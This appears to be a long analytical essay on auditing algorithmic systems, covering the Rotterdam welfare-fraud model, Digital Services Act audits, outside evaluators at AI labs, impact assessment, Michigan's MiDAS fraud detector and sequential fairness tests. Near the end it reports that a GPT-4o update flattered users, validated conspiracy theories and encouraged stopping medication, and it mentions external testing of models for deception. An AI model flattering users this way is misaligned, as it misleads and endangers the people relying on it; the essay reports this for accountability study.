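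According to Braun, Constantaras and colleagues in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, the reporters asked dozens of cities for similar material, and Rotterdam gave them the most. The city released the code that trained the model and, after long negotiations, the model itself. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts summarising each variable instead, but it mistakenly left the data in the file with the charts. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) notes that the public did not get a full picture of how the model worked until six years after its introduction.

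The model used 315 facts about each person. It passed them through 500 decision trees, each of which corrected errors left by the earlier ones, and produced a score between 0 and 1.

The code contained a test for whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the highest scores. The city confirmed that it had never run this test, but a city official told the reporters that staff had run similar tests and found over-represented groups (Pulitzer Center, *Inside the Suspicion Machine*, 2023, a reprint of the WIRED article). The city removed some variables and kept using the model.

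The article also reports that the system recorded the general comments field as 1 if a caseworker had written anything in it and 0 if it was empty, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. Someone who only tested the model might have learned that comments affected the score without suspecting that the system ignored their content.

The training data covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated. Only 52 of them were under 27, though a representative sample would have had about 880. Youth nevertheless raised the score more than any other characteristic. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of recipients the city had picked at random. The model was therefore trained on an unrepresentative group of welfare recipients.

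With the model file, the reporters could run controlled tests. They made two copies of the training data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to land in the top tenth. Changing a person's Dutch from good to poor made them 2.22 times as likely to land there. The code and data also revealed more than 130 rules about which facts belong together (a parent, for instance, must have at least one child), which the reporters used to avoid testing people who could not exist.

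Women's real scores were on average only 0.01 higher than men's. When the reporters changed only sex in the controlled test, the difference rose to almost 0.02, so other differences between the men and women had partly offset the effect of sex.

Small differences in score could move a person a long way up the list. The article starts with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranks 16,815th on a list where 30,000th is the most suspicious. Changing the person's gender to female adds 4,542 places, having two children adds 2,134, the end of a long relationship adds 3,267 and trouble paying bills adds 1,959. Together, these changes move the person to 28,717th, past 27,000th, above which an investigation becomes likely.

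The evidence about impact came mostly from reporters' interviews with more than a dozen people who had been through investigations. In one case, investigators searched a mother's laundry, counted the toothbrushes in her home and questioned her about her private life in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint. Lighthouse Reports' earlier *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* had found that hundreds of people lost their benefits after high scores led to investigations.

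The reporters could not measure how often the model was wrong about each group, because the city withheld the labels showing who had broken a rule. Without them, nobody outside the city can tell whether women with high scores were more or less likely to have broken a rule than men with the same scores. Having the labels would not have settled this, since the city finds more fraud in the groups it investigates more closely. The audit established the type and severity of the harm, but not how many of the people investigated in each group were innocent.

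The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If random checks find violations in 21 of 100 people, checks on people selected by the model would find them in about 32 of 100. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom the reporters consulted, called the model's performance "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh given these figures, but about two-thirds of the people investigated would still have done nothing wrong, and many of the rest might have made honest mistakes on a form.

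Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, before the reporters obtained it. According to a companion article from the Pulitzer Center, government-backed auditors had found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results. The reporters' later audit showed how the discrimination worked. The city accepted the overall findings and concluded that measures of Dutch language skills were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

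### Assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act

The reporters depended on one city's goodwill and a clerical error, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors a legal right to information. The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, these companies must assess the risks their services create for fundamental rights, elections, public health and children, among other things. They must then reduce those risks.

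Every year an independent auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act. The company must give the auditor all relevant data, access to its premises and answers to questions. Outsiders who read X's published code reached 13 dead ends, but an auditor could ask for the missing material. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative. If it is either of the last two, the company has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it will not.

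In theory this combination is strong, because the assessment identifies possible harms and the auditor can use any of the three methods to check for them. But the Act requires companies to assess risks "diligently" and to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, without saying how much harm is too much. An auditor can therefore pass a company after confirming that it has a procedure and follows it. The company also chooses and pays the auditor.

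The first audit reports came out in November 2024. The European Commission issued the first fine under the Act in December 2025, based on its own investigation. It fined X €120 million because the blue checkmark misled users, the public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and the company had obstructed researchers' access to public data. A functional test of the recommendation system would not have found any of these problems.

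In February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm from features such as endless scrolling, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including the time that children spent on the app at night. TikTok rejected the finding. If the Commission is right, TikTok already had data that an impact auditor would want but left it out of its risk assessment.

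### Outside evaluators at AI companies

The AI developer Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They could examine procedures and models together, as the governance and model layers require. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic said it was granting this access because it could not publish everything relevant to safety, some of which would help malicious users or competitors.

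The team has six members. Syzov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* that they have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, which should discourage Anthropic from abusing this power.

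OpenAI has allowed outsiders to test unfinished models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these tests covered deception, cyberattacks and the ability to work for long periods without supervision, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The outside teams use their own methods to judge a particular ability, so this work is closer to a model audit than a governance audit.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of these staff.

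The objection about authority is the strongest. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. An auditor under the Digital Services Act also has a right to information that the company cannot revoke, although the company can hire a different auditor the following year. Still, METR's freedom to publish gives it some leverage, because Anthropic would have to explain why it had ended the arrangement.

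Funding is a separate problem. Anthropic also pays Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. There were also no standards for such work. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

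Even with complete access, evaluators at Anthropic could not do an application audit of the hiring tool, because the employer has the shortlists and neither the developer nor its evaluators would normally see who got an interview.

### What published audits leave out

Such gaps between organisations are common. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) searched 4,259 documents for AI audits that examined how a system's parts work together, or how the system works with its users and other systems. They found 58, of which 38 mainly proposed a method rather than applying an existing one.

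The 58 documents mentioned 33 qualities an audit might measure, most often technical performance. Only three were specific to joining parts together. Six documents covered compatibility, for example whether two programs use matching versions. Five covered completeness, such as whether an audit includes all the settings in which people use the system. Four covered oversight, meaning who has the authority to overrule the system or stop it. Some documents described their audits as covering a whole system, but those audits measured only the model inside it and would miss, for example, recruiters who ignore the hiring tool's scores.

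Davis and colleagues also compared the documents with aviation, where independent auditors follow common standards. Fewer than half of the documents called anyone involved an "auditor", almost three-quarters took an internal approach, and fewer than one in twenty referred to an established standard. Only 15 described a role for outside suppliers, and developers of general-purpose models hardly ever worked with the companies building on those models to trace faults between their systems. The search ended in November 2024 and relied mainly on academic databases, so it missed the newest arrangements and probably much private work.

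Some failures begin with a loss of access to a model rather than a faulty output. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial company that lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted the service for more than 60 accounts. An auditor of a hiring tool that runs on another company's model should therefore also find out what happens to applications when the model is unavailable.

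## Does impact assessment integrate the other methods?

Suppose three auditors have audited the hiring tool. The code auditor found no programming errors, the functional auditor found that the tool marks down career breaks and explains its scores badly, and the impact auditor found a ratio of 0.75. The employer still has to decide what these results mean together and whether to keep using the tool. One proposal is to decide this through an impact assessment, because a thorough assessor needs the other findings anyway.

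### The argument and its supporters

The argument has four steps:

1. What finally matters about an algorithmic system is its effect on people.
2. Nobody can judge those effects without knowing the system's purpose, how it reaches decisions and how reliable it is.
3. Code and functional audits supply much of that knowledge.
4. A full impact assessment must therefore take in their findings, and the effects determine which findings matter.

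Two sources each support part of this claim. Shea Brown, Jovana Davidovic and Ali Hasan, in an article summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, write that regulators mainly want to know an algorithm's "negative impact on the rights and interests of stakeholders" and which features or situations cause it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, similarly plans each organisation's audit around the potential harm to people and their rights, according to its *A guide to AI audits*.

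Mökander, Floridi and two co-authors point out in their 2021 proposal for continuous auditing that nobody can call an output biased without some idea of the alternatives. Lam and colleagues hold that a sound analysis of disparate impact first requires an examination of the organisation's governance and its risk assessment. Even a simple impact ratio depends on choices, such as whether to count interviews or hires as success, and an auditor can't judge those choices without knowing how the employer uses the tool.

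The clearest statement that audits belong inside assessments is a definition in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), which says that an algorithmic audit can form part of a risk or impact assessment. Because the definition doesn't require assessments to include an audit, it doesn't establish that impact assessment integrates the other methods.

None of these authors combines the four steps. Emre Kazim and Adriano Koshiyama, who work at University College London and the auditing company Holistic AI, come close in their terminology. One of their papers lists technical audits of privacy, fairness and performance under AI impact assessment. Holistic AI's glossary entry *Impact assessment*, which credits that paper and another of theirs, defines the term as the ongoing study of a system "and its impact", which is broad enough to include technical tests.

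Kazim, Denny and Koshiyama (2021), in *AI auditing and impact assessment*, predict that organisations will integrate data protection assessments with AI audits and impact assessments. This prediction concerns how privacy law and AI governance fit together, and it leaves open whether audits belong inside assessments. Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven (2022), in *Algorithm Auditing*, imagine a new industry of auditing and assurance, so auditing is the wider term there. Mökander and Axente (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, cite earlier work by Koshiyama and others in which assessment, meaning the evaluation of a system's behaviour and capacities, is one of four activities within a full audit, alongside development, mitigation and assurance.

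### The eight-step procedure

The main textual support for the argument comes from the 2021 proposal, which reviewed existing frameworks for ethics-based auditing and concluded that they converge on a procedure based on impact assessments. It summarized that procedure in eight steps taken from the Information Accountability Foundation, a nonprofit that works on data policy. The steps appear below, applied to the hiring tool.

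| Step | What the employer would do | Where code or functional evidence enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the system's purpose | State that the tool should find people who can do the job | A functional auditor checks whether the purpose is lawful and whether the tool serves it |
| 2. Define standards or verifiable criteria | Decide, for example, that a first name must never change a score | None yet, but the criteria determine what auditors will test |
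| 3. Disclose the process, the data and the parties involved | Explain what the tool reads in a CV and who set the cut-off | A code auditor confirms both, using the training data as well if the tool learned its rules |
| 4. Assess the impact on individuals, communities and the environment | Estimate who will lose interviews | Paired tests show which details cost applicants points |
| 5. Evaluate whether the benefits and the reduced risks justify using the system | Weigh faster hiring against lost interviews | Nothing new |
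| 6. Determine how reliable, safe and transparent the system is | Check that scores are stable and explanations true | Functional tests, and code review for errors |
| 7. Document the results | File them with the version of the tool | Records of both kinds of audit |
| 8. Reflect and evaluate periodically | Review the shortlists and revise the tool | Both kinds of audit again after each update |

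The eight steps do not mention code audits or functional tests, but the employer would struggle to complete six of them honestly without one or the other. This is good evidence that judging impact takes technical knowledge.

The employer decides whether the tool is justified before finding out how reliable it is. A bad test result could reopen the decision at the periodic review, but by then applicants might have lost interviews. It would be better to test reliability before making the decision.

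Some technical evidence isn't available early in a project. In its draft guidance on AI, the ICO told organisations to start their data protection assessments as early as possible and to explain any margins of error that might affect fairness. Kazim and colleagues, who reviewed the draft, argue that it is hard to discuss margins of error before anyone has built a few models. The employer could describe the hiring tool's purpose on the first day of the project, but would have to return to the assessment once there was a model to test.

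The convergence is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the frameworks came from data protection authorities, which already used impact assessments and would be expected to design similar frameworks. The review warned that frameworks with this background tend to cover only certain concerns, such as privacy. It then proposed its continuous audit, and did not claim that an impact assessment already combines the methods.

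The "ethical data impact assessment" that Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (PCPD) published in *Data Stewardship Accountability, Data Impact Assessments and Oversight Models* gives even less space to technical evidence. It has four sections: purpose, data, impact and decision. The data section includes questions about how reliable the sources are, but no section is devoted to the reliability of the system. An organisation can therefore follow a recognised assessment procedure without a full technical examination.

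### Choosing which findings matter

Another part of the argument is that effects determine which technical findings matter. Brown, Davidovic and Hasan developed the relevancy matrix to identify those findings. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), the auditor lists the interests an algorithm could affect in its context, scores the algorithm on a set of metrics, and then records how relevant each metric is to each interest. The metrics to worry about are those with a low score and high relevance.

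For the hiring tool, a small matrix might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Metric | Score | Relevance to a fair chance of an interview | Relevance to learning why one was rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from coding errors | Good | High | Low |
| Equal treatment of people with career breaks | Poor | High | Low |
| Accuracy of explanations | Poor | Low | High |
| Speed of scoring | Poor | Low | Low |

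The tool scores badly on speed, treatment of career breaks and explanations. The employer can address speed later, but the other two need attention now. Without the columns on applicants' interests, all three poor scores would look equally urgent.

A risk assessment can also change how an auditor measures something. Lam and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that spreads candidates over several pages. Recruiters are much more likely to contact people on the first page, so an auditor who knows this should check whether the impact ratio accounts for page placement.

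Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool accepts 300 of each. The impact ratio is exactly 1. The first page shows 100 of the 600 accepted candidates, 70 men and 30 women. Recruiters contact half of the people on that page and a tenth of everyone else:

- men contacted: 35 + 23 = 58
- women contacted: 15 + 27 = 42

The impact ratio for being contacted is 42 ÷ 58, or about 0.72. The calculation based on acceptance was correct, but it measured the wrong event.

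Both examples support the claim that thinking about effects should guide technical work, but they also show its limits. The matrix can rank only what someone has thought to measure, so Raji and colleagues advise auditors to listen in interviews for anything the metrics don't cover. They also warn against treating metrics as ends in themselves.

The ranking also depends on who draws it up. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts Canada's assessment, in which the project team judges the risks, with one for Britain's National Health Service that uses a panel of patients, doctors and nurses. A panel of rejected applicants might rank explanations first, while a team of recruiters might care more about speed.

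Brown, Davidovic and Hasan presented their method as an algorithm audit, although it does what supporters of the integration argument want from an impact assessment. All three later co-wrote the framework by Lam and colleagues, in which a risk assessment is one of three sections of an audit, alongside governance and disparate impact.

### Wrong whatever the effects

Some systems are objectionable even if they cause no harm that an impact auditor could measure. Mökander and colleagues argue that a product with an illegal or unethical purpose should not be on the market, however well it works. *Saving Face* (2020), a study of facial recognition audits, similarly recommends that an audit begin by questioning whether the product's use is ethical at all. Benchmark results can be a reason to halt deployment, but they cannot justify it.

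An unfair procedure raises the same problem. An employer might tell applicants that the tool will judge their experience, when it actually picks a shortlist at random from everyone who meets the minimum requirements. If men and women do equally well and the employer fills its posts with competent people, examining the shortlists would reveal nothing wrong. But a functional auditor who submitted the same application twice might get two different answers, and applicants could fairly complain that they had been deceived.

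Defenders of the argument can answer that deception is an effect on people because it violates their rights. This is a reasonable use of the word. Mantelero (2018) designed an assessment centred on human rights because existing models focused too closely on data processing or were too complicated. Brown, Davidovic and Hasan also include rights as well as interests.

But if every wrong counts as an impact, the claim that only impacts matter is true by definition and gives an auditor no guidance. Assessors also tend to weigh impacts against one another. The Hong Kong model ends with a decision about whether benefits and reduced risks balance, which an organisation can plot on a "heat map" of significance, likelihood and the strength of its controls. An unlawful purpose cannot be weighed in this way, because a benefit such as faster hiring does not make it lawful.

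The better solution is to treat lawfulness and fair procedure as conditions a system must meet before anyone weighs its effects. The Hong Kong model partly does this by deliberately putting its questions about legal obligations in the opening section. Setting such conditions keeps impact assessment workable as a procedure, but it means giving up the claim that only effects matter in the end.

### Evidence that nobody has checked

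An assessor can also include technical evidence without knowing whether it is sound. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that risk and impact assessments usually have five components: identifying risks, ranking them, planning how to reduce them, monitoring them and communicating the results. None of these is a test of the system, though an assessor may need tests to do them well. The Canadian team that assessed Knockri relied on the supplier's evidence of equal treatment, so the form contained a technical finding that the team had not verified.

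Evidence may also come from the wrong setting. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2025), a report on company practice, says that some organisations use one assessment for several comparable uses of AI, and that it is unclear which uses count as comparable. For example, an employer could include test results for office jobs in an assessment that also covers nurses.

The natural response is to have someone check the assessment. Under the Hong Kong scheme, an internal review determines whether staff carried out the assessment competently and honestly and resolved the problems they found, and whether the organisation is doing what it planned. Lam and colleagues want an independent auditor to do more than read the file, for example by examining official communication logs or watching the company rerun its bias calculation during an interview to see whether the result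 matches the one it submitted.

These checks would make an assessment much more trustworthy, but they are audits. The reply therefore implies that an assessment can't reliably integrate technical findings on its own. The Ada Lovelace Institute reaches a similar conclusion. It writes that identifying and assessing risks does not ensure that anyone avoids them, and it calls for using assessment, assurance and audit together.

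According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a legal requirement for an "audit" may mean either a self-assessment, such as an algorithmic impact assessment, or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. An employer that only had to assess itself could therefore truthfully say that it had complied with a law requiring an audit.

A related objection is that impact auditors may have no use for technical findings. Mökander and colleagues tell them to disregard a system's design and purpose, and an auditor who does so does not integrate the other methods. This refutes the idea that impact *audits* unite the methods, but it does not apply to impact *assessment*, which usually starts by describing the system's purpose. In Mökander and colleagues' own audit design, though, auditors inspect the assessment. The auditor of an application should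 confirm that the organisation tested it and assessed its impact properly before launch.

### Judgements without a pass mark

Unlike an audit as Lam and colleagues define it, an impact assessment doesn't have to end in a pass or a fail, so a rejected applicant may not learn from the assessment whether the tool was acceptable.

The eight-step procedure provides an answer by requiring the organisation to define verifiable criteria near the start. For example, the employer could promise to suspend the tool if changing a first name altered more than one decision in a thousand. An auditor could test the tool against that threshold and report a pass or a fail.

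Not every part of the assessment can work this way. No test can establish whether faster hiring justifies a given number of lost interviews, and two careful assessors could disagree about it. This problem is hardly unique to assessments. Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system with fixed benchmarks, from risk audits, which ask open-ended questions about how it works and what might go wrong. They want both because nobody can write standards in advance for every use of a general-purpose model. Lam and colleagues' definition suits audits that certify compliance, but it excludes much of what others call auditing.

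Access Partnership, a policy consultancy, and Workday, which sells human resources software, suggest that governments could set "regulatory backstops" for assessments that companies conduct themselves, while keeping the assessments adaptable. Adaptability is useful when technology changes quickly, but it is also convenient for companies that would otherwise have to meet a fixed standard. The employer should therefore at least write down its criteria before it sees any results.

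### Rival frames

Many authors see no need for a leading method. Mökander and Axente call code, functional and impact audits complementary and say that auditors can combine them. But they give impact a special role, arguing that an audit must include some continuous monitoring of effects because systems may change as they interact with their surroundings. They don't require the same for code.

It is hard to disagree that the methods are complementary, which is why the employer should commission several kinds of audit. If the budget then covers either better explanations or a fix for the problem with career breaks, somebody has to rank the two problems. The relevancy matrix helps with that ranking.

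A stronger alternative to impact assessment as the integrating method starts with the organisation. Mökander separates technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's outputs, from process-oriented ones, which examine how a company manages quality. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between audits, which look at outcomes, usually after deployment, and tend to be punitive, and assurance. Assurance looks at both outcomes and the processes that produce them, can take place throughout development, and can be more constructive. Mökander and Axente say that ethics-based auditing mainly serves to inform, formalise, assess and connect a company's existing governance structures.

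The case for starting there is that the organisation determines whether anyone runs the right tests and acts on them. The Hong Kong model explicitly depends on competent staff with clear responsibilities and separate duties. Mökander and colleagues point to commercial software that classified the sex of darker-skinned women less accurately than that of lighter-skinned men. The companies quickly improved their products after researchers published this, which suggests that they could have found and fixed the problem earlier with better risk management.

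The same case also counts against using a process audit as the overall framework, because researchers found the fault by testing outputs. A review of procedures might have found a well-run quality department that had never compared the groups. Mökander describes a similar danger in workplace safety, where an audit can become a box-ticking exercise that gives people a false sense of security. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that governance audits affect discrimination only indirectly and that other audits deal with it better. Discrimination is the main worry about the hiring tool, so it would be strange to make the final judgement on the tool in a process audit.

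Mökander recommends combining process audits with technical audits, and does not propose that process audits should have priority. The 2026 distinction also allows both, since assurance includes outcomes. These sources give good reasons for examining the organisation, but weaker ones for using that examination to decide which harms matter most.

### The version that survives

An impact assessment is a sensible place to collect code and functional findings and rank them by what they mean for the people affected. But a full assessment does not by its nature unite the methods, because assessors need evidence that they often cannot produce or verify themselves, and they have to reject some purposes without weighing any effects.

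For the hiring tool, the employer would have to establish that the purpose is lawful and that applicants know how the tool will assess them. The employer would then set its criteria, attach test results for the version it plans to use, and let an independent auditor rerun the tests. If a test failed, the employer would reconsider whether to use the tool. Canada's peer reviews are fairly close to this, but departments need them only at Level II and above.

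## The objection that impact audits find harm too late

An impact audit measures what has happened to people, so it cannot start until a system has affected some of them. Critics object that this is too late. In 2020, Raji and colleagues argued for audits inside companies before launch. They wrote that external audits tend to happen after deployment, "when the system has already negatively impacted users", and that problems that emerge after launch can be difficult or impossible to trace to their source.

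The objection that audits find harm too late was meant to apply to external audits of every kind. But an outside code or functional auditor can avoid this problem if given access early enough, while an impact auditor can't.

### Michigan's fraud detector

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a $52 million automated system, to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The agency badly needed money. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that it had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that a state auditor had found it was not collecting fraud penalties. MiDAS accused people of fraud and automatically charged them large fines. The news site Bridge Michigan reports that the state later acknowledged that no human had checked the computer's conclusions.

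| Date | Event | Time since MiDAS started |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | End of the period covered by the disputed accusations | 22 months |
| February 2016 | The state auditor finds that only 8% of appeals ended with fraud confirmed | 28 months |
| Late 2016 | The agency rechecks 22,427 cases and finds no fraud in 20,965 of them | About 3 years |
| August 2017 | The agency announces the result of its full review: 62,784 cases, 49,910 people | Nearly 4 years |
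| January 2024 | A court approves a $20 million settlement | Over 10 years |

The auditor's finding appears in Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The usually quoted error rate of 93% comes from the partial recheck described in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The full review reversed 85% of the accusations, according to the same outlet's later *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

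Almost all of this delay was unnecessary. MiDAS made about 2,700 accusations a month. If someone had picked 20 at random after the first month and asked for the evidence, about 17 would have been wrong. The check could have been quick, because when lawyers later asked for evidence, neither the agency nor the state could offer any. If the agency had stopped the system at the end of its second month, it would have made about 5,500 accusations instead of 62,784.

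The agency also cut off its best source of warnings, because wrongly accused people do not complain about accusations they never hear of. In April 2016 the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify accused people properly, so they could not appeal in time.

### How much delay is unavoidable

The hiring tool's fault is harder to spot than MiDAS's because no single rejection looks wrong. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply every week. The tool shortlists 30% of the men and 22.5% of the women, so each week it rejects 37 or 38 women it would have shortlisted at the men's rate.

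An auditor needs enough applicants to distinguish this gap from chance. A standard test accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, and is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the expected size. The number of people it needs in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shortlisting rates and 7.85 follows from the choice of 5% and 80%. The table keeps the men's rate at 30%.

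| Women's rate | Gap, in percentage points | Applicants needed in each group | Weeks | Women who lose a place by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 7.5 | 536 | 1.1 | 40 |
| 26.25% | 3.75 | 2,250 | 4.5 | 84 |
| 29% | 1 | 32,600 | 65 | 326 |

Halving the gap halves the number of women harmed each week but makes the wait for enough data roughly four times as long, so about twice as many women lose out before anyone can detect it. This is the strongest part of the objection, because a slight fault can harm people for more than a year before even a diligent auditor can find it.

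The rest of the delay comes from how people organise audits. If an employer commissions one audit a year, as New York City's law requires, about 1,950 women could lose a place before the next audit, although 40 such losses would be enough to detect the 7.5-point gap. The 1,950 assumes that the fault begins just after an audit. If it arrives with an update at a random time of year, the average is about half that. Slow negotiations lengthen the delay. If the employer takes eight weeks to release its records and another eight to change the tool, 600 more women lose a place.

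### Checking as the data arrive

The auditor doesn't know the size of the gap in advance, so can't know whether to wait for 536 applicants or 32,600. Running the standard test every week and stopping when it finds a gap makes a false alarm more likely, because each test is another chance for one. Over a year of weekly tests at the 5% level, a perfectly fair tool would have almost a one-in-three chance of failing at least once.

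Sequential tests allow for these repeated looks. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, explain theirs through an imaginary gambler who suspects that a system is unfair. For the hiring tool, the gambler starts with $1. In each round the auditor draws one man and one woman from the new applicants, and the gambler bets that the man will do better:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(M − W)]

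M is 1 if the tool shortlists the man and 0 if it doesn't, and W is the same for the woman. λ is the share of wealth at stake. With λ = 0.2, the gambler gains 20% when the tool shortlists only the man, loses 20% when it shortlists only the woman, and otherwise breaks even.

If the tool treats men and women alike, wins and losses are equally likely and the gambler makes no money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however often the auditor checks. The auditor can therefore stop and report a gap as soon as the gambler has $20, with a false-alarm risk of no more than 5%.

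With the hiring tool's real rates, only the man gets through in 23.25% of rounds and only the woman in 15.75%. The gambler takes a little over 400 rounds on average to reach $20, and by then about 31 women have lost a place. This gambler was lucky to guess both whom the tool favours and roughly the best stake. Chugg and colleagues' method takes longer because the gambler first stakes nothing, adjusts the stake after every round and can bet in either direction.

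Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with ordinary tests on credit, census and health insurance data, using models they knew to be unfair. Repeating an ordinary test without correction occasionally found the unfairness sooner, but it had a very high rate of false alarms. A corrected version, which halved the permitted risk of a false alarm with each successive test, was usually slower than betting. The betting method also kept its guarantee when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, which makes it useful for software that changes after launch.

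However, it is still slow to detect small gaps, because its expected waiting time grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. The wait is even longer when the law tolerates some difference, because the auditor then has to show that the gap exceeds the tolerance.

In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) measured this effect with a different sequential test. They audited models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, allowing a difference of 5 percentage points between men and women and a maximum of 4,000 queries. When the true gap was about 17 points, the test found the violation in every run, after about 200 queries on average. When the gap was about 9 points, the test needed around 2,400 queries, and more than a quarter of runs ended without a decision.

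On another measure, which counted only people who did earn more than $50,000, the test was inconclusive in 80% of runs when the gap was 7.5 points and in 70% when it was 8.2 points. A fixed test on all 3,362 such people in the data was right every time, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had used the same people to define the right answer.

The hiring tool's auditor has the same problem with the four-fifths rule. Detecting the gap takes about a week of applications, but the auditor needs about 10,800 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of proving that the ratio is below 0.8. (The earlier figure of 5,300 was for a sample that shows a ratio of exactly 0.75.) Collecting that many applications takes more than 21 weeks, during which about 800 women lose a place. An employer that acts only on a proven breach of the rule will act much later than one that investigates any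 clear gap.

### Pooling complaints

Outsiders seldom get weekly records, but the people affected can report what happened to them. A single rejected applicant cannot tell bad luck from discrimination. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting such reports and testing, as they arrive, whether any group files far more than its share of the population would suggest.

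Suppose people returning from parental leave make up 10% of the hiring tool's applicants but file 20% of the complaints, twice their share. Part of the reason may be that they complain more readily, so the auditor has to assume a limit on how much more readily. If they file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful event as the average applicant, their true risk of harm is at least 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 times the average.

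Dai and colleagues tried their method on the American government's database of reported vaccine side effects. Covid-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in young men. Doctors noticed the condition in early 2021, before anyone had established which group was most at risk. The researchers replayed the reports in the order they arrived and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex. The method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between 22 February and 20 April 2021, depending on the test and its settings.

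The earliest date comes from a test whose guarantee holds only approximately in small samples. The stricter tests needed at least 61 reports and did not signal a problem until 23 March at the earliest. The researchers also already knew to look for myocarditis, while a database administrator would first have had to learn to do so from doctors' case reports. Even so, the replay suggests that officials could have identified the group at risk with fewer reports than the later studies used.

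A second experiment, with mortgages, is closer to hiring. It used 2019 data on about 183,000 people whom three large American lenders had turned down, and simulated who would complain. The betting version of the test usually flagged groups whose financially healthy members were in fact refused more often, at about 1.7 times the average rate. But it needed from about 400 to more than 16,000 reports, depending on who complained and how large an excess the test required. In one simulation, where people in poor financial health complained most, the quickest test flagged groups whose true risk was on average only 5% above normal.

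Somebody also has to pool the reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the vaccine database, which officials monitor for unusual patterns, with the complaint database of the American consumer finance regulator. That regulator passes each complaint to the company concerned, which must reply. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that has followed from them.

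People can pool complaints informally on social media. In the third week of April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it validating conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. The company withdrew the update about a week later. But this fault affected almost everyone and made for entertaining posts. Social media is less likely to reveal a slight penalty for career breaks in hiring software, which would affect fewer people and be less entertaining to post about. Many rejected applicants do not even know that software scored them.

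### Looking before launch

The usual remedy for late findings is to forecast harm before deployment. For the hiring tool, the simplest forecast is to run last year's applications through it. With 26,000 applications from men and 26,000 from women, an auditor could find the 7.5-point gap before anyone lost an interview because of the tool. The five-stage internal audit that Raji and colleagues designed allows for such tests, and the Canadian and European impact assessments could use them. Skipping this step is hard to justify. But last year's applicants did not know about the tool, and no recruiter had seen its scores, so the forecast leaves out how people will respond to it.

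A pilot uses the system on a limited number of real cases. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises the trial. Both limit how many people a fault can harm. A "shadow" trial, in which the tool scores new applications but recruiters decide without seeing the scores, can bring that number close to zero.

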